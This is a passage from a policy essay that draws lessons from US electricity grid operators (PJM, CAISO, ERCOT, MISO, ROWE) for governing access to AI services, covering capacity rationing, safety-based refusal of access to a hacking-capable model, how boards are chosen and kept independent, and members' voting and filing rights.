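In the earlier dispatch example, the plants can produce at most 150 megawatts. If demand stays above that however high the price goes, the operator has to order utilities to disconnect customers. Utilities usually rotate the blackouts among neighborhoods and try to spare lines that supply hospitals and emergency services. But their lists of essential sites can be wrong. In Texas in February 2021, utilities cut power to natural gas facilities that were missing from the lists, which left power plants even shorter of fuel.

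An AI operator could rank its users similarly. Suppose it normally answers 100 million requests an hour and then loses several data centers. The table shows which users it might serve, in millions of requests, if it could answer only 60 million or 30 million an hour.

| Users | Normal | Capacity of 60 | Capacity of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals and emergency services | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Firm customers, including the provider's own chatbot | 45 | 45 | 25 |
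| Interruptible work | 50 | 10 | 0 |

In the worst case, firm customers would each get about 56 percent of their usual service, and the provider's chatbot would be cut by the same proportion as its competitors. The operator would have options that a grid lacks, such as giving slower answers or using a smaller model. It could also rank requests by purpose, so that a hospital's emergency room came first and its billing office waited with everyone else.

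Every customer would have a reason to call its work an emergency, so the operator would need to approve priority uses in advance and limit how much capacity each could claim. Governments would also want high priority. Wiseman and McHale note that grid operators already argue against making national defense data centers interruptible, because the centers' backup generators might fail.

After service is curtailed, customers should be able to check what happened. According to comments to FERC compiled by NAESB, the energy industry's standards board, companies that run power lines must post a notice with their reasons when they curtail service, and keep the supporting evidence. The American Public Power Association wanted the notices to also identify which customers lost service, including the line owner's own customers.

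### Refusing access for safety

An AI operator would sometimes have to ask what a customer plans to do with its service, which a grid operator rarely has to do. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to nearly 50 selected partners. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* presents this as a head start for the organizations that defend critical software. Selling the model to anyone on published terms would have made it available to attackers too.

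The first group to get this head start included Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. The last three have invested in Anthropic. They may have been chosen because much of the world runs on their products, but an outsider could not rule out favoritism. Tech Jacks Solutions pointed out that Anthropic had not published its selection criteria or documented any way to appeal. Anthropic also sells Claude Security, which scans code for flaws, so it competes with some of the companies that would want Mythos. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says that Claude Security uses its publicly available models.

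US officials soon objected to wider access, citing security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* added that they thought Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). In June it invited another 150 organizations, including power, water and health care providers, on the condition that they met its security requirements. A successor, Mythos 5, was later unavailable for a time, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page records that the company restored access for some US organizations after the government approved it.

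On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary process for such models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reprints the order with comments from CNAS researchers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers can give the government access up to 30 days before other partners, and the government and developer choose those partners together. The order rules out compulsory licensing. CNAS's Vivek Chilukuri points out that it doesn't resolve what happens if a developer and the government disagree about whether a model is covered. It also includes no way for an organization to appeal if it is turned down as a partner.

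### Who should decide, and who should hear appeals

A provider knows its model best, but its interests differ from the public's. Suppose access would be worth $1 million to an applicant, and misuse would cause $10 billion of damage. Granting access is in the public interest if the chance of misuse is below 1 in 10,000. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely, and the provider also considers its own profit. If the applicant would pay it $50,000 but take $200,000 of business from its own products, the provider gains by refusing even a perfectly safe applicant.

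The government is not neutral, even though it has no rival product. The NSA, which decides which models are covered, was among the early users of Mythos, so it also competes with other users for capacity. CNAS's Caleb Withers notes that the government had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company declined to make its models available for "all lawful purposes". Officials who control access could use that control to pressure a provider in a similar dispute.

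Dividing the decision would reduce both problems. A public authority could judge how dangerous a model was and set the criteria for using it, while an independent operator applied those criteria to each applicant. A separate panel, cleared to see classified evidence, could hear appeals under a short deadline. The operator would tell refused applicants why it refused them and what would change the decision, though it might have to withhold details that would help an attacker pass the check.

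An existing customer in a commercial dispute should normally keep its service while an appeal is pending. Windsurf got five days' notice, which leaves little time for any appeal. A new applicant for a dangerous model should wait until the appeal is decided, because cutting off a user later would not undo an attack.

Foreign users would be harder to protect. Chilukuri notes that even close allies such as Canada and Australia got access to Mythos only in the week of the order. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), the European Commission had to reach its own agreement with Anthropic, which it confirmed on June 1. A hospital in a smaller country would have little influence over an American panel unless the rules gave it the right to appeal.

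### Telling a safety ground from a commercial one

Ramzanali and Rajan try to let providers refuse service on safety grounds. Under their draft, providers would not have to serve companies that a foreign adversary controls or that the government has identified as security risks. Another exception is badly worded. Read literally, it means that the law does not require a provider to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". The drafters presumably meant that a provider may refuse service to protect against such activity. Even if the wording were corrected, the provider would decide what counted as protection until someone challenged its decision.

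A reviewer could start by checking whether the rule existed before the applicant asked for access and whether the provider's own product teams had to follow it. An applicant refused for weak security should be able to fix the weakness and get in. If the provider then raises a new objection, or if only the applicant's owner has changed, the provider is probably refusing for commercial reasons. When a provider cites capacity, as Anthropic did in the Windsurf case, a reviewer could check whether customers of similar size also lost access in the same week.

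The White House's objections to wider Mythos access show why an operator should state each reason for delaying or refusing access separately. A chip shortage is a reason to make an applicant wait until new chips arrive, while a security risk is a reason to refuse the applicant even when chips are available.

The provider should also refuse no more access than the danger requires. A provider worried about hacking could offer an applicant a version of the model that declines hacking requests. If it refused to let a legal software company use even that version to draft contracts, it would be hard to believe that safety was the reason.

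## Choosing the board and keeping it independent

Under any access rules, someone has to decide the hard cases, such as whether a chip shortage justifies turning a rival away. At a grid operator, those decisions can reach the board. FERC requires operators to be independent of market participants but doesn't specify who should choose the board. At PJM, the companies that use the grid choose it, and in California the governor does. Both methods have run into serious trouble.

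### What makes a board independent

The simplest protection is a ban on financial ties. PJM excludes from its board anyone who has been a director, officer or employee of a member company or its affiliates in the two years before the election. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) proposed a wider ban in 2005, under which its search firm could not put forward anyone who worked for, advised or had a financial interest in an electricity business anywhere in the United States. The Metropolitan Water District of Southern California objected that few people with a strong reputation in the field would qualify. FERC accepted the nationwide ban in its *Order on Petition for Declaratory Order and Remand* (2005) but offered to consider a narrower one if CAISO could not fill its seats.

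PJM now has the same worry about its two-year cooling-off period. When FERC asked whether one year would be enough, PJM (2026) supported dropping the period altogether to attract more candidates, and argued that its code of conduct and its rules on financial interests would handle any conflicts. Such rules can make a new director sell shares in a utility, but they do much less about loyalty to former colleagues or the hope of working in the industry again.

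The length of a term determines how quickly the people who choose a board can change it. PJM's nine directors serve three-year terms, with three seats up for election each year, so voters could replace a majority in two annual elections. PJM has proposed single nine-year terms, with one seat up for election each year. Replacing a majority would then take five years, and directors would have less reason to please the voters because they could not run again after a full term. But a poor director could stay for nine years. The board and PJM's members would evaluate each director every three years, but the proposal does not specify what would happen after a bad evaluation.

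A long term protects directors only if nobody can easily cut it short. Under CAISO's bylaws at the time of the 2005 order, removing a director required the votes of two-thirds of the board and the approval of a state oversight body. This rule protects directors who have angered a utility or the governor, but it also protects directors whose colleagues tolerate their poor work.

Open meetings let outsiders hear a director's reasons, though they don't change who can appoint or remove directors. PJM publishes the results of its board's votes on changes to its governing documents. It has also offered to hold open sessions on major independent decisions, where each director could make a statement before voting, as FERC's commissioners do.

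A board also needs to know whom it should serve. PJM's operating agreement requires its board to ensure reliable operation and a competitive, non-discriminatory market, and to prevent any member or group of members from having undue influence. When FERC asked whether PJM's documents should explicitly state a duty to serve the public interest, PJM answered yes but offered no wording. Such a duty would help a director resist a lobbyist, but the public could enforce it only if the documents also specified who could bring a complaint.

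### PJM's members vote out their chair

PJM's nominating committee has eight people (PJM, 2025). Each of the five membership sectors elects one: transmission owners, power plant owners, other suppliers, local distributors and large or organized customers. The other three are board members, one of whom chairs the committee without a vote. The sectors therefore hold five of the committee's seven votes before the full membership votes.

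In May 2025 the committee nominated three people for three seats, so members could accept or reject each nominee but not choose among rivals. Two were incumbents, Terry Blackwell and the board chair, Mark Takahashi. The committee had reviewed their qualifications and service the previous autumn and decided to support both. The third, Matt Nelson, was a former Massachusetts utility regulator.

PJM's *Minutes, Members Committee* (2025) give the results on a scale where each of the five sectors counts for one point:

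| Nominee | Score out of 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Matt Nelson | 4.539 | Elected |
| Terry Blackwell | 2.173 | Not elected |
| Mark Takahashi | 1.538 | Not elected |

A representative of Exelon, a large utility, moved to reconsider both defeats. Takahashi resigned before the meeting resumed the next day. Members then voted to suspend the rule requiring publication of the usual voting report on any reconsideration, and declined to reconsider Blackwell. The minutes give only total scores, so an outsider cannot tell from them which sectors rejected the chair or why.

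*Power companies shake up PJM, remove board chair* (Behr, 2025) reported that some observers called the vote a sharp rebuke over rising prices and possible power shortages. The price in PJM's capacity auction had risen ninefold the previous summer. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, had demanded a limit on payments to power plants and said he would consider pulling his state out of the market. In February 2025 PJM asked FERC for a price cap and floor. Customers and plant owners may have voted the same way for opposite reasons, with customers angry about the original price and plant owners angry about the cap.

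Letting members vote would let them reject the chair of a board that had lost their confidence without proving misconduct. But a director who wants another term has to keep enough sectors happy, and a necessary rule may anger several of them at once.

After the May vote, PJM asked FERC for more time to find new candidates, according to RTO Insider's *PJM Members Committee*, and the two seats stayed empty for more than four months. In September members filled them with Robert Ethier, a longtime executive at New England's grid operator, and Le Xie, a Harvard engineering professor. Neither was obviously any company's favorite. The members' influence probably comes more from the threat of rejection than from their choice of replacements. The new chair, David Mills, said after the May vote that stakeholders wanted stronger communication with the board and that the board had already taken steps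 to provide it. That could be healthy responsiveness or the start of deference, and outsiders would have trouble telling which.

PJM denies that its board is reluctant to act alone and lists many rule changes that the board proposed without agreement among the members. One was a February 2026 filing to extend the price cap and floor, which the White House and the governors of every state in the region supported. The filing is good evidence that the board can defy some of its members, but weaker evidence of general independence, because the board was doing what powerful politicians wanted.

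Those politicians also want a formal role. RTO Insider reported that the region's states were seeking the right to nominate two board members. PJM has since supported giving states places on the nominating committee, but expects that members would have to approve the change. If the states received three voting places, the sectors would have five of ten votes instead of five of seven, so members would be voting to give up their majority on the committee.

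### California replaces its users with a governor

California began with an even stronger version of user control. A 1996 state law created CAISO with a board that represented 11 classes of stakeholders. By late 2000, when soaring prices and shortages had put the state's electricity market in crisis, the board had 26 members. FERC found that the members had "such difficulty reaching decisions" that the board had become ineffective, and that they were under pressure from various sources. It ordered CAISO to replace them with people independent of the market.

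The state acted first, passing a law in January 2001 that allowed the governor to appoint a new five-member board. The state's attorney general sued to make the old members resign, and they left two days later. FERC's *Order Concerning Governance of the California Independent System Operator Corporation* (2002) lists the governor's choices: a member of his administration, one of his senior advisers, a lawyer from a consumer group, another lawyer and the head of a Silicon Valley business association.

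That same month the governor authorized the state's Department of Water Resources to buy electricity, and the department became the largest buyer in California's wholesale market. The governor now controlled the market's biggest customer and also appointed the board that ran part of the market.

CAISO and two of the state's utilities argued that the new board was independent. The law barred board members from having ties to market participants. Members had a legal duty to serve only CAISO, had to disclose their investments, met in public and could be fined for misconduct. These are most of the protections a careful designer would include, but none of them dealt with the governor's conflict of interest.

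Consultants who audited CAISO for FERC gave a mixed verdict. They thought the governor's board had served its purpose during the emergency, and FERC agreed that it had managed the crisis better than the old board. But CAISO's officers reported pressure to give the water department's staff access to the control room and to key market information. Power suppliers assumed that the governor's office was directing or approving everything CAISO did. A federal report found that developers of new plants feared the state would receive favorable treatment. Most of this evidence concerns pressure and suspicion rather than proven favors, but suspicion was still a serious problem in a state that needed investors to build power plants.

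In July 2002 FERC ordered CAISO to install an independent board by January 2003, with separate committees to advise the board on behalf of users and the state. CAISO and two state agencies took FERC to court.

They won in *California Independent System Operator Corporation v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, where Sentelle (2004) wrote for the federal appeals court in Washington that FERC had no power to replace the board. FERC had relied on its authority to correct unfair "practices" that affect electricity rates. The court held that this authority covered only practices closely related to rates, and that choosing directors was too remote. If FERC could replace this board, the court reasoned, it could also select a utility's chief executive or replace the board of a company such as Duke Energy.

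The court pointed out that FERC could refuse to recognize CAISO as an ISO, but FERC's lawyer had told the judges that this would be too drastic. FERC later noted that it might still withhold particular permissions from an operator whose board was not independent enough, which would be a more usable threat. A legislature that created an AI operator could avoid the problem by giving the regulator explicit power over how the operator chooses its board.

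CAISO returned in 2005 with a compromise. A search firm would find at least four candidates for each open seat, and 36 stakeholders, six from each of six classes, would rank them. The governor could appoint someone who was not on the list, subject to confirmation by the state senate, but could not remove a director afterwards. FERC accepted this and found the existing board independent.

The governor still had the final choice, so the new procedure probably mattered less than a change at the end of 2002, when the water department lost its authority to buy power for the utilities. CAISO argued that this loss had removed FERC's main concern, because the governor no longer represented the market's dominant buyer.

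### A separate board for the western market

The governor's role became a problem again when CAISO tried to expand its markets across the West. *Pathways Bill Paves the Way for a Reliable, Affordable Western Grid* (Rubin Shen, 2025) describes the California governor's power to appoint CAISO's board as a long-standing barrier to a regional market. Rubin Shen works for a clean energy trade group that supported the change, but the concern is easy to understand, because a utility in Idaho would be following market rules approved by a board that another state's governor had appointed.

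California kept CAISO's board in place but will let CAISO hand the regional market rules to a different board from January 1, 2028. The law, Assembly Bill 825, passed the state senate 34–0 and the assembly 74–1, according to LexBlog, and the governor signed it in September 2025.

The new body is the Regional Organization for Western Energy (ROWE). *A New Energy Governance Structure Is Coming to Western U.S. Markets*, from the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, explains how ROWE selects its first board. A nominating committee with members from utilities, consumer advocates, nonprofits, state regulators and others recommends candidates to a temporary board, which appoints the directors. State regulators have one vote on the committee and no veto. The board can remove a director only by a two-thirds vote. Anyone may attend board meetings.

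The West-Wide Governance Pathways Initiative (2026), the group that designed ROWE, planned a demanding timetable. A search firm would submit qualified candidates in July, the committee would interview them twice, and the temporary board would choose by the end of September. The group was also seeking $8 million to $9 million in start-up money from stakeholders, grants and loans. Early contributions from market participants could make a new board feel indebted to them, so a compulsory charge on all users would be safer.

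On December 1, 2026, CAISO and ROWE announced how they would divide the work. ROWE would have sole authority over the regional market rules, while CAISO would run the markets on ROWE's behalf. CAISO's board would keep control of transmission service, grid planning and new connections. CAISO's *ISO announces organizational changes in support of independent markets governance*, published two days later, adds that CAISO will set up a separate division for the western markets and consult ROWE when choosing the division's head.

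Under this arrangement, ROWE's board will direct work done by people whose employer answers to a different board. If ROWE wanted a rule that CAISO's managers disliked, it would depend on those managers to estimate the cost and write the software. An AI operator that relied on the provider's engineers would have the same problem, probably worse, because few other people could check the engineers' estimates.

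Potential users are treating the board's independence as a condition of joining. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells power from dams in the Pacific Northwest, had been planning to use a competing market run by Southwest Power Pool. *Bonneville eyes switch to CAISO's EDAM from Southwest Power Pool's Markets+* (Howland, 2026) reported that the agency was considering CAISO's market instead if CAISO met certain governance criteria. Bonneville can make that demand because it has two markets to choose from. Customers of an indispensable AI provider would have no alternative, so they would have to rely on a regulator to make the demand for them.

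### Politicians in Texas, directors in the Midwest

While western states were trying to avoid control by one governor, Texas gave its politicians more control over ERCOT, the state's main grid operator. ERCOT's board used to combine industry representatives with outside directors, several of whom lived in other states. After the deadly winter storm of February 2021, the legislature created a three-person committee to choose eight directors. The governor, the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the state house each appoint one member of the committee, which uses an outside firm to find candidates. The directors must live in Texas and have no financial stake in its electricity market.

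The argument for this method is that voters can punish the politicians responsible if the grid fails again, which they could not do to a committee of power companies. Dividing the appointments among three officials should also stop any one of them from filling the board with allies. That protection is weak when all three belong to the same party, as they have in Texas since 2003.

MISO, the Midwestern operator, is often cited as a better model than PJM. Its members also elect the board, but sitting directors outnumber stakeholders by three to two on the nominating committee. This makes it harder for users to punish a director by blocking a renomination, but directors may choose people who think as they do.

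MISO's method of choosing directors has not stopped utilities from bypassing the operator, as Entergy did with its "local" projects. In 1999, FERC described PJM and MISO as having the same basic structure, with an independent board above advisory committees of stakeholders. Much of the difference between them is in who may propose rule changes, and a better way of choosing directors would not by itself give PJM's board the right to propose them.

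### Capture by members or by politicians

| Operator | Who finds or proposes candidates | Who chooses | Who may gain too much influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | A committee on which users have five of seven votes | Users | The largest users |
| MISO | A committee of three directors and two stakeholders | Users | Sitting directors |
| CAISO | A search firm, with rankings from 36 stakeholders | The governor and state senate | The governor |
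| ERCOT | A search firm | A committee appointed by three state leaders | The party in power |
| ROWE (first board) | A committee of industry, consumer and state representatives | A temporary board | The groups on the committee |

Users and politicians tend to push a board in different directions. Suppose a rule would cost ten million households $5 a year each and bring ten companies $5 million each. The companies would send lawyers to every meeting, while few households would notice the charge. Or suppose a price cap would save each household $50 before an election but cost it $200 later by discouraging new power plants. A governor could easily support the cap, even though companies would be right to oppose it.

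Capture by users is harder to see than political control, because even directors with no conflicts of interest may avoid proposals that would anger the users who re-elect them. WRI reports this problem at Southwest Power Pool, whose members, mostly utilities, elect the board. Scholars have found that the board can act independently on paper but that the utilities influence it heavily in practice. Political control can take effect much faster, as when California's governor replaced a whole board within a month.

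A better design would divide the choice so that neither group could make it alone. Users could have a minority of the seats on a nominating committee that also included consumer advocates and state officials. An elected official could then choose from the committee's list but, unlike California's governor, could not add names to it. Long single terms would reduce the influence of both groups. If terms lasted nine years and one of nine seats came up each year, a governor who served one four-year term could fill only four seats, unless members resigned.

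Even this design depends on who picks the nominating committee. It would also fail if the official who made the appointments controlled a large buyer, as California's governor did in 2001.

### Who chooses the boards of AI companies

The leading AI laboratories have experimented with their boards more than most companies have, to try to protect a mission from investors. A grid operator's board is instead supposed to protect users from one another and from the network's owners.

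Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of its directors. Anthropic designed the trust so that the number of directors it elects would rise in stages to a majority of the board. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees choose their successors. A large enough majority of stockholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

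Under OpenAI's October 2025 reorganization, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the directors of the company that runs ChatGPT. The Foundation's board also fills its own vacancies, and at the time of the reorganization nearly all of its members sat on the company's board too. Anyone on both boards would have to judge their own performance as a company director. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured commitments on safety and governance before allowing the change, so public officials have some oversight, though they do not choose directors.

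Shareholders elect the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. But the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own shares with extra voting power, which together give them about half of the votes.

| Company | Who appoints directors | Who can remove them | Formal role for users or the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Trust, for up to a majority, and stockholders | The Trust, for the directors it elects | None in choosing directors |
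| OpenAI | The Foundation | The Foundation | Oversight by two attorneys general |
| Google (Alphabet) | Shareholders, with the founders dominant | Shareholders, with the founders dominant | None beyond owning shares |

Anthropic's trustees come closest to meeting the grid's ban on financial ties. But the directors they elect help run a company that sells Claude Code and competes with some of its customers. An independent trustee could believe that Anthropic's mission requires the company to refuse a rival's request. FERC's test concerns control by market participants, and a laboratory that sells its own products is a market participant however carefully it chooses its directors. The Trust and the Foundation are therefore poor substitutes for an independent operator's board, although they may be useful for other purposes.

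OpenAI's history also shows that a board can have the legal power to remove someone but be unable to make the removal last. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Almost all the company's employees threatened to leave, many for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. An AI operator's board could face similar pressure if the only people able to run the models were loyal to the provider. The operator would need its own senior engineers and a contract that required the service to continue during a dispute.

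Directors for such a board would also be hard to find. Many people who understand the leading models own shares in the companies that make them or hope to work there, and a ban as broad as California's would exclude most of them. An operator could instead let a minority of directors come from those companies, provided they had sold their shares and waited two years. It could look for the rest among people who have run hospitals, utilities or other large services that depend on computers.

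An AI provider's users should have some say in board nominations, but they range from rival laboratories to schools. If each company had one vote, thousands of small software firms could outvote hospitals. If votes depended on spending, the biggest customers would dominate, and they might include the provider's competitors. Both problems would be smaller if the nominating committee had separate seats for rivals, essential services, other businesses and consumers.

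If the government appointed the board, the official making the appointments might also control a major customer, as happened in California. The National Security Agency already uses advanced models and decides which ones the government reviews. If federal agencies became major customers of an indispensable provider, a president who chose the operator's board would also control one of its largest users. Congress could require those agencies to buy access on the same published terms as everyone else and keep their officials out of the nominations. But the president would still have an interest in how the board treated those agencies, so it would be safer to give the power to appoint to a body that did not buy the service.

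## Voting and the right to propose rule changes

Choosing directors well achieves little if they cannot change the rules. PJM's board can propose changes to the capacity market on its own, but it needs a two-thirds vote of the members to propose changes to the energy market or regional planning. In July 2026 FERC's chair told PJM and its members to agree on reforms by the end of September. The members voted to keep their veto, and by early December FERC did not appear to have overruled them.

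### How the members vote

The Members Committee holds the final votes, using the same five sectors that elect the board. Each sector's score on a proposal is the share of its votes in favor, from 0 to 1. PJM adds up the five scores, and the proposal passes if the total exceeds 3.335, just over two-thirds of the maximum of 5.

Suppose the sectors split over a new rule like this:

| Sector | Score |
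|---|---|
| Transmission owners | 0.2 |
| Power plant owners | 0.3 |
| Local distributors | 1 |
| Large or organized customers | 1 |
| Other suppliers | 0.8 |
| Total | 3.3 |

The rule fails, although every distributor, every customer and most of the other suppliers wanted it.

Any two united sectors can block a rule. If the transmission owners and plant owners all vote no, the other three sectors can reach only 3, and a rule needs more than 3.335 to pass. The two sectors can defeat three unanimous sectors as long as their own scores add up to 0.335 or less, so about a sixth of each could vote yes. In the example, their scores add up to 0.5, and they block the rule only because a fifth of the other suppliers also vote no. A single sector cannot block a rule, because the other four can reach 4.

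The result can also differ sharply from a simple count of members. Other suppliers, a sector that includes traders and power marketers, make up two-thirds of the voting members, according to Blumsack, but have only a fifth of the weight. If they all opposed a rule and everyone else supported it, the rule would pass with a score of 4 and the support of a third of the members. Some weighting makes sense, since otherwise the many trading firms could outvote the utilities that own the wires. But PJM's founding members chose these particular sectors and weights, and different ones would produce different winners.

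Households have very little voting weight. Altenburg (2026), in *A “Grave Legitimacy Crisis” at PJM*, counts 22 voting members in the customers' sector, including large industrial companies, plus 15 state consumer advocates who vote in the same sector. If everyone in the sector voted, the advocates would control about 0.4 of the 5 points, or 8 percent.

Proposals usually pass through lower committees first, where each of a company's affiliates can cast its own vote. Transmission owners have more than three times as many affiliates as voting members, and plant owners more than twice as many. The extra votes help them decide which proposals reach the final vote, but customers and distributors can still reject those proposals there.

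### Two coalitions and many absentees

PJM publishes how each member votes in the Members Committee, so researchers can study who sides with whom. Blumsack has done much of this work, including studies with Kyungjin Yoo in 2018 and Nicholas Johnson in 2026. This research has found two fairly strong coalitions on the most contentious issues. Transmission owners tend to vote with plant owners in a suppliers' coalition, and distributors tend to vote with large customers in a buyers' coalition. The suppliers' coalition has blocked capacity market changes that might have lowered costs, and the buyers' coalition has blocked ones that might have raised them.

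Blumsack concludes that neither coalition consistently gets its way and that the main result is a "culture of 'no'". Some other scholars think the system favors the incumbents who designed it. Both can be right, because if each side can block the other, the existing rules stay in place, and those who profit from them can keep them without winning a vote.

In February 2019 a supplier proposed a compromise plan to change how PJM prices standby reserves. The plan had broad support in a lower committee, but distributors and large customers defeated it in the Members Committee. Blumsack notes that it would have passed with a threshold of 3.0, so the vote must have been close.

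Over thirteen years, about 60 percent of eligible members never voted in the Members Committee, according to research by Zachary Teti and Blumsack. Some of them may have joined only to trade and had no interest in the rules. But following the process also takes staff time and technical knowledge, which a large utility is more likely to have than a small supplier. In a recent proceeding on very large power users, only a small percentage of the other suppliers voted. A sector's score can therefore reflect the votes of only a few companies.

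Deadlock among members does less damage where the board can act without them. In 2023, PJM's members considered 20 proposals to rework the capacity market, and RTO Insider reported that none reached the voting threshold. That vote was only advisory, so the board sent FERC its own reforms in October. Twelve proposals for connecting power plants faster also failed to win enough support, and PJM filed its own plan in February 2026. The members were just as divided on these questions as on reserve prices, but the board could move ahead because it had the right to file.

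### Who has to prove what

Under section 205 of the Federal Power Act, a public utility such as PJM can propose a change to its rates or rules, but it must show that the change is just and reasonable. Altenburg explains that FERC must generally accept a proposal that meets this test, even if the commissioners would prefer something else. They can reject a bad proposal, suspend it or order a hearing, but they usually cannot write their own version. The utility can expect an answer within 60 days.

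Anyone can bring a case under section 206, including customers, states and FERC itself. But they must first prove that the existing rule is unjust and unreasonable. FERC can then replace it with any just and reasonable rule, whether or not the complainant wanted that rule.

Suppose FERC would accept any penalty between $8 and $12 per megawatt-hour for a plant that fails to deliver power. The current penalty is $9, and PJM's board thinks $11 would work better. Under section 205, the board can get $11. Under section 206, it would lose, because $9 is already reasonable. If the current penalty were $5, the board could win under section 206 but still end up with $8, because FERC would choose the replacement.

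At PJM, the right to use section 205 depends on which document contains the rule:

| Document | Main subjects | Who can propose a change under section 205 |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff | Transmission service, new connections, the capacity market | The board, after consulting members and transmission owners; the owners, for their own revenue and rates |
| Reliability Assurance Agreement | How much capacity suppliers of electricity must have | The board |
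| Operating agreement | Energy and reserve markets, regional planning, voting, election of directors | PJM, with two-thirds of the weighted vote; the members themselves |

The board normally has to consult for at least seven days before changing the tariff, or 24 hours if the grid or customers face imminent harm. The voting rules are in the operating agreement, so a change to them under section 205 must pass a vote under the existing rules.

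After the 2019 defeat, PJM took its reserve-pricing plan to FERC under section 206. FERC largely approved it in May 2020, fourteen months after PJM filed, but reversed part of that decision in December 2021. The members' veto delayed the plan by forcing PJM to prove that the old prices were unlawful, which took much longer than 60 days.

PJM has also tried to take more rules out of the members' control. In 2024 it asked FERC for independent filing rights over regional planning, and the transmission owners proposed related changes. FERC rejected the owners' proposal because of a problem with one amendment. A federal appeals court upheld that decision in June 2026, according to *DC Circ. Backs FERC Rejection Of Grid-Planning Deal* (Dreid, 2026).

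The utilities' filing rights have stronger protection than the members' veto. When FERC approved PJM's restructuring in 1997, it required the transmission owners to give up their right to propose changes in how they charged others to use their lines. The owners sued. In *Atlantic City Electric Company v. FERC* (2002), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that Congress had given utilities this right in section 205 and that FERC could not take it away, though utilities could give it up voluntarily. This protection helped PJM's owners keep control of local projects.

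### How other operators divide the power

No other US operator gives its members as much unilateral power as PJM does.

| Operator | Members' votes | How the right to file works |
|---|---|---|
| PJM | More than 3.335 of 5, binding for the operating agreement | Board, members and transmission owners each control different rules |
| MISO | Advisory | States share some rights |
| Southwest Power Pool (SPP) | Two groups, transmission owners and transmission users | States share some rights |
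| New York | 58 percent for most questions | Board and members normally have to agree |
| New England | 60 percent for market rules | Members can send FERC an alternative to the operator's proposal |
| California | No formal votes | The operator files after consulting users |

Under New England's "jump ball" method, if enough members support an alternative market rule, the operator must submit it to FERC alongside its own, and FERC can choose either. This gives users real influence without letting them stop the operator from filing. SPP counts votes so that if one of its two groups gives a proposal enough support, the other cannot defeat it.

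Blumsack finds no evidence that votes in New York and New England have led to stalemates like PJM's, and suggests that their lower thresholds may be part of the reason. On PJM's scale, the threshold would be 2.9 in New York and 3.0 in New England. At 3.0, it would take at least two completely united sectors to block a rule that everyone else wanted. But New York's operator covers only one state, and PJM has an unusually large membership, so the thresholds may not explain much of the difference.

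An advisory process doesn't end disagreements. Users who lose the argument in California or the Midwest can still protest to FERC, but they have to show that a rule is unreasonable, whereas at PJM opposition from two sectors might be enough to block it.

### FERC gives PJM a deadline

From 2009 to 2011, PJM's members discussed redistributing filing rights but did not reach agreement. The question became urgent when prices rose. The capacity price went from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $269.92 the next year and $329.17 the year after, according to *Corporate PJM members shoot down consumer advocate proposal to reform grid operator* (Power Play NJ, 2026). At those prices, 500 megawatts of capacity would earn about $5 million in the first year and $60 million in the third. Demand from data centers was growing faster than supply, and two auctions in a row had failed to attract much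 new generation.

On July 23, 2026, FERC's chair, Laura Swett, told a conference on PJM's governance that the operator faced "a grave legitimacy crisis", Utility Dive reported. Some transmission owners were openly discussing leaving. Swett said FERC would impose its own reforms if PJM and its stakeholders did not agree on reforms by the end of September. She wanted fundamental changes, according to *FERC warns PJM’s power market players against inaction* (Tamborrino, Camacho and Aton, 2026).

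Commissioner David LaCerte blamed a culture in which directors failed to use their authority because they feared losing their seats. If he is right, the members' influence extends well beyond the rules they have a binding vote on.

Two large utilities that own transmission lines in PJM were surprisingly open to giving up some power. American Electric Power, which had said it might leave PJM, supported an advisory stakeholder process and broader filing rights for the operator. PSEG, a New Jersey utility, preferred other reforms but was willing to accept an advisory process. The transmission owners were therefore not united behind a veto in July.

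State officials wanted more than an advisory role. Kelsey Bagot, who chairs Virginia's utility commission, said the states' three meetings a year with the board were unproductive. In comments before the conference, OPSI (2026), the organization of utility commissions in PJM's region, asked that governors be able to move their proposals through the stakeholder process even if members objected.

### PJM's eight reforms

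PJM had already made the case for unrestricted filing rights before the conference, in comments by PJM (2026). In August FERC (2026) announced mediated talks, which would begin in September, and invited PJM to circulate a first set of reforms beforehand. PJM offered eight:

- Move the rules for the energy market, reserves and regional planning out of the operating agreement, so that the board could file changes without the members' approval.
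- Make the members' votes advisory and add two faster procedures, one of them almost entirely in writing.
- Abolish a senior committee that duplicates much of the Members Committee's work.
- Extend directors' terms from three years to nine.
- Hold some board meetings in public.
- Let states submit proposals to FERC through PJM on resource adequacy, which means having enough power plants to meet future demand.
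- Bring governors' offices into OPSI and let OPSI put forward resource adequacy proposals on equal terms with members and PJM.
- Give states seats on the committee that nominates directors.

The states would have to meet several conditions to get a proposal to FERC. A supermajority of the states and a majority of the Members Committee would have to approve it. The states would also have to sign an agreement with PJM about their shared responsibilities, and the board could refuse to file anything it thought would endanger the grid. PJM had proposed to free itself from the members' veto while leaving the states subject to a weaker one.

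PJM surveyed its members in early August, and 52 companies replied. They showed little consensus on most questions. Many answered "maybe", which PJM took as a sign of room to negotiate.

### The members approve their own plan

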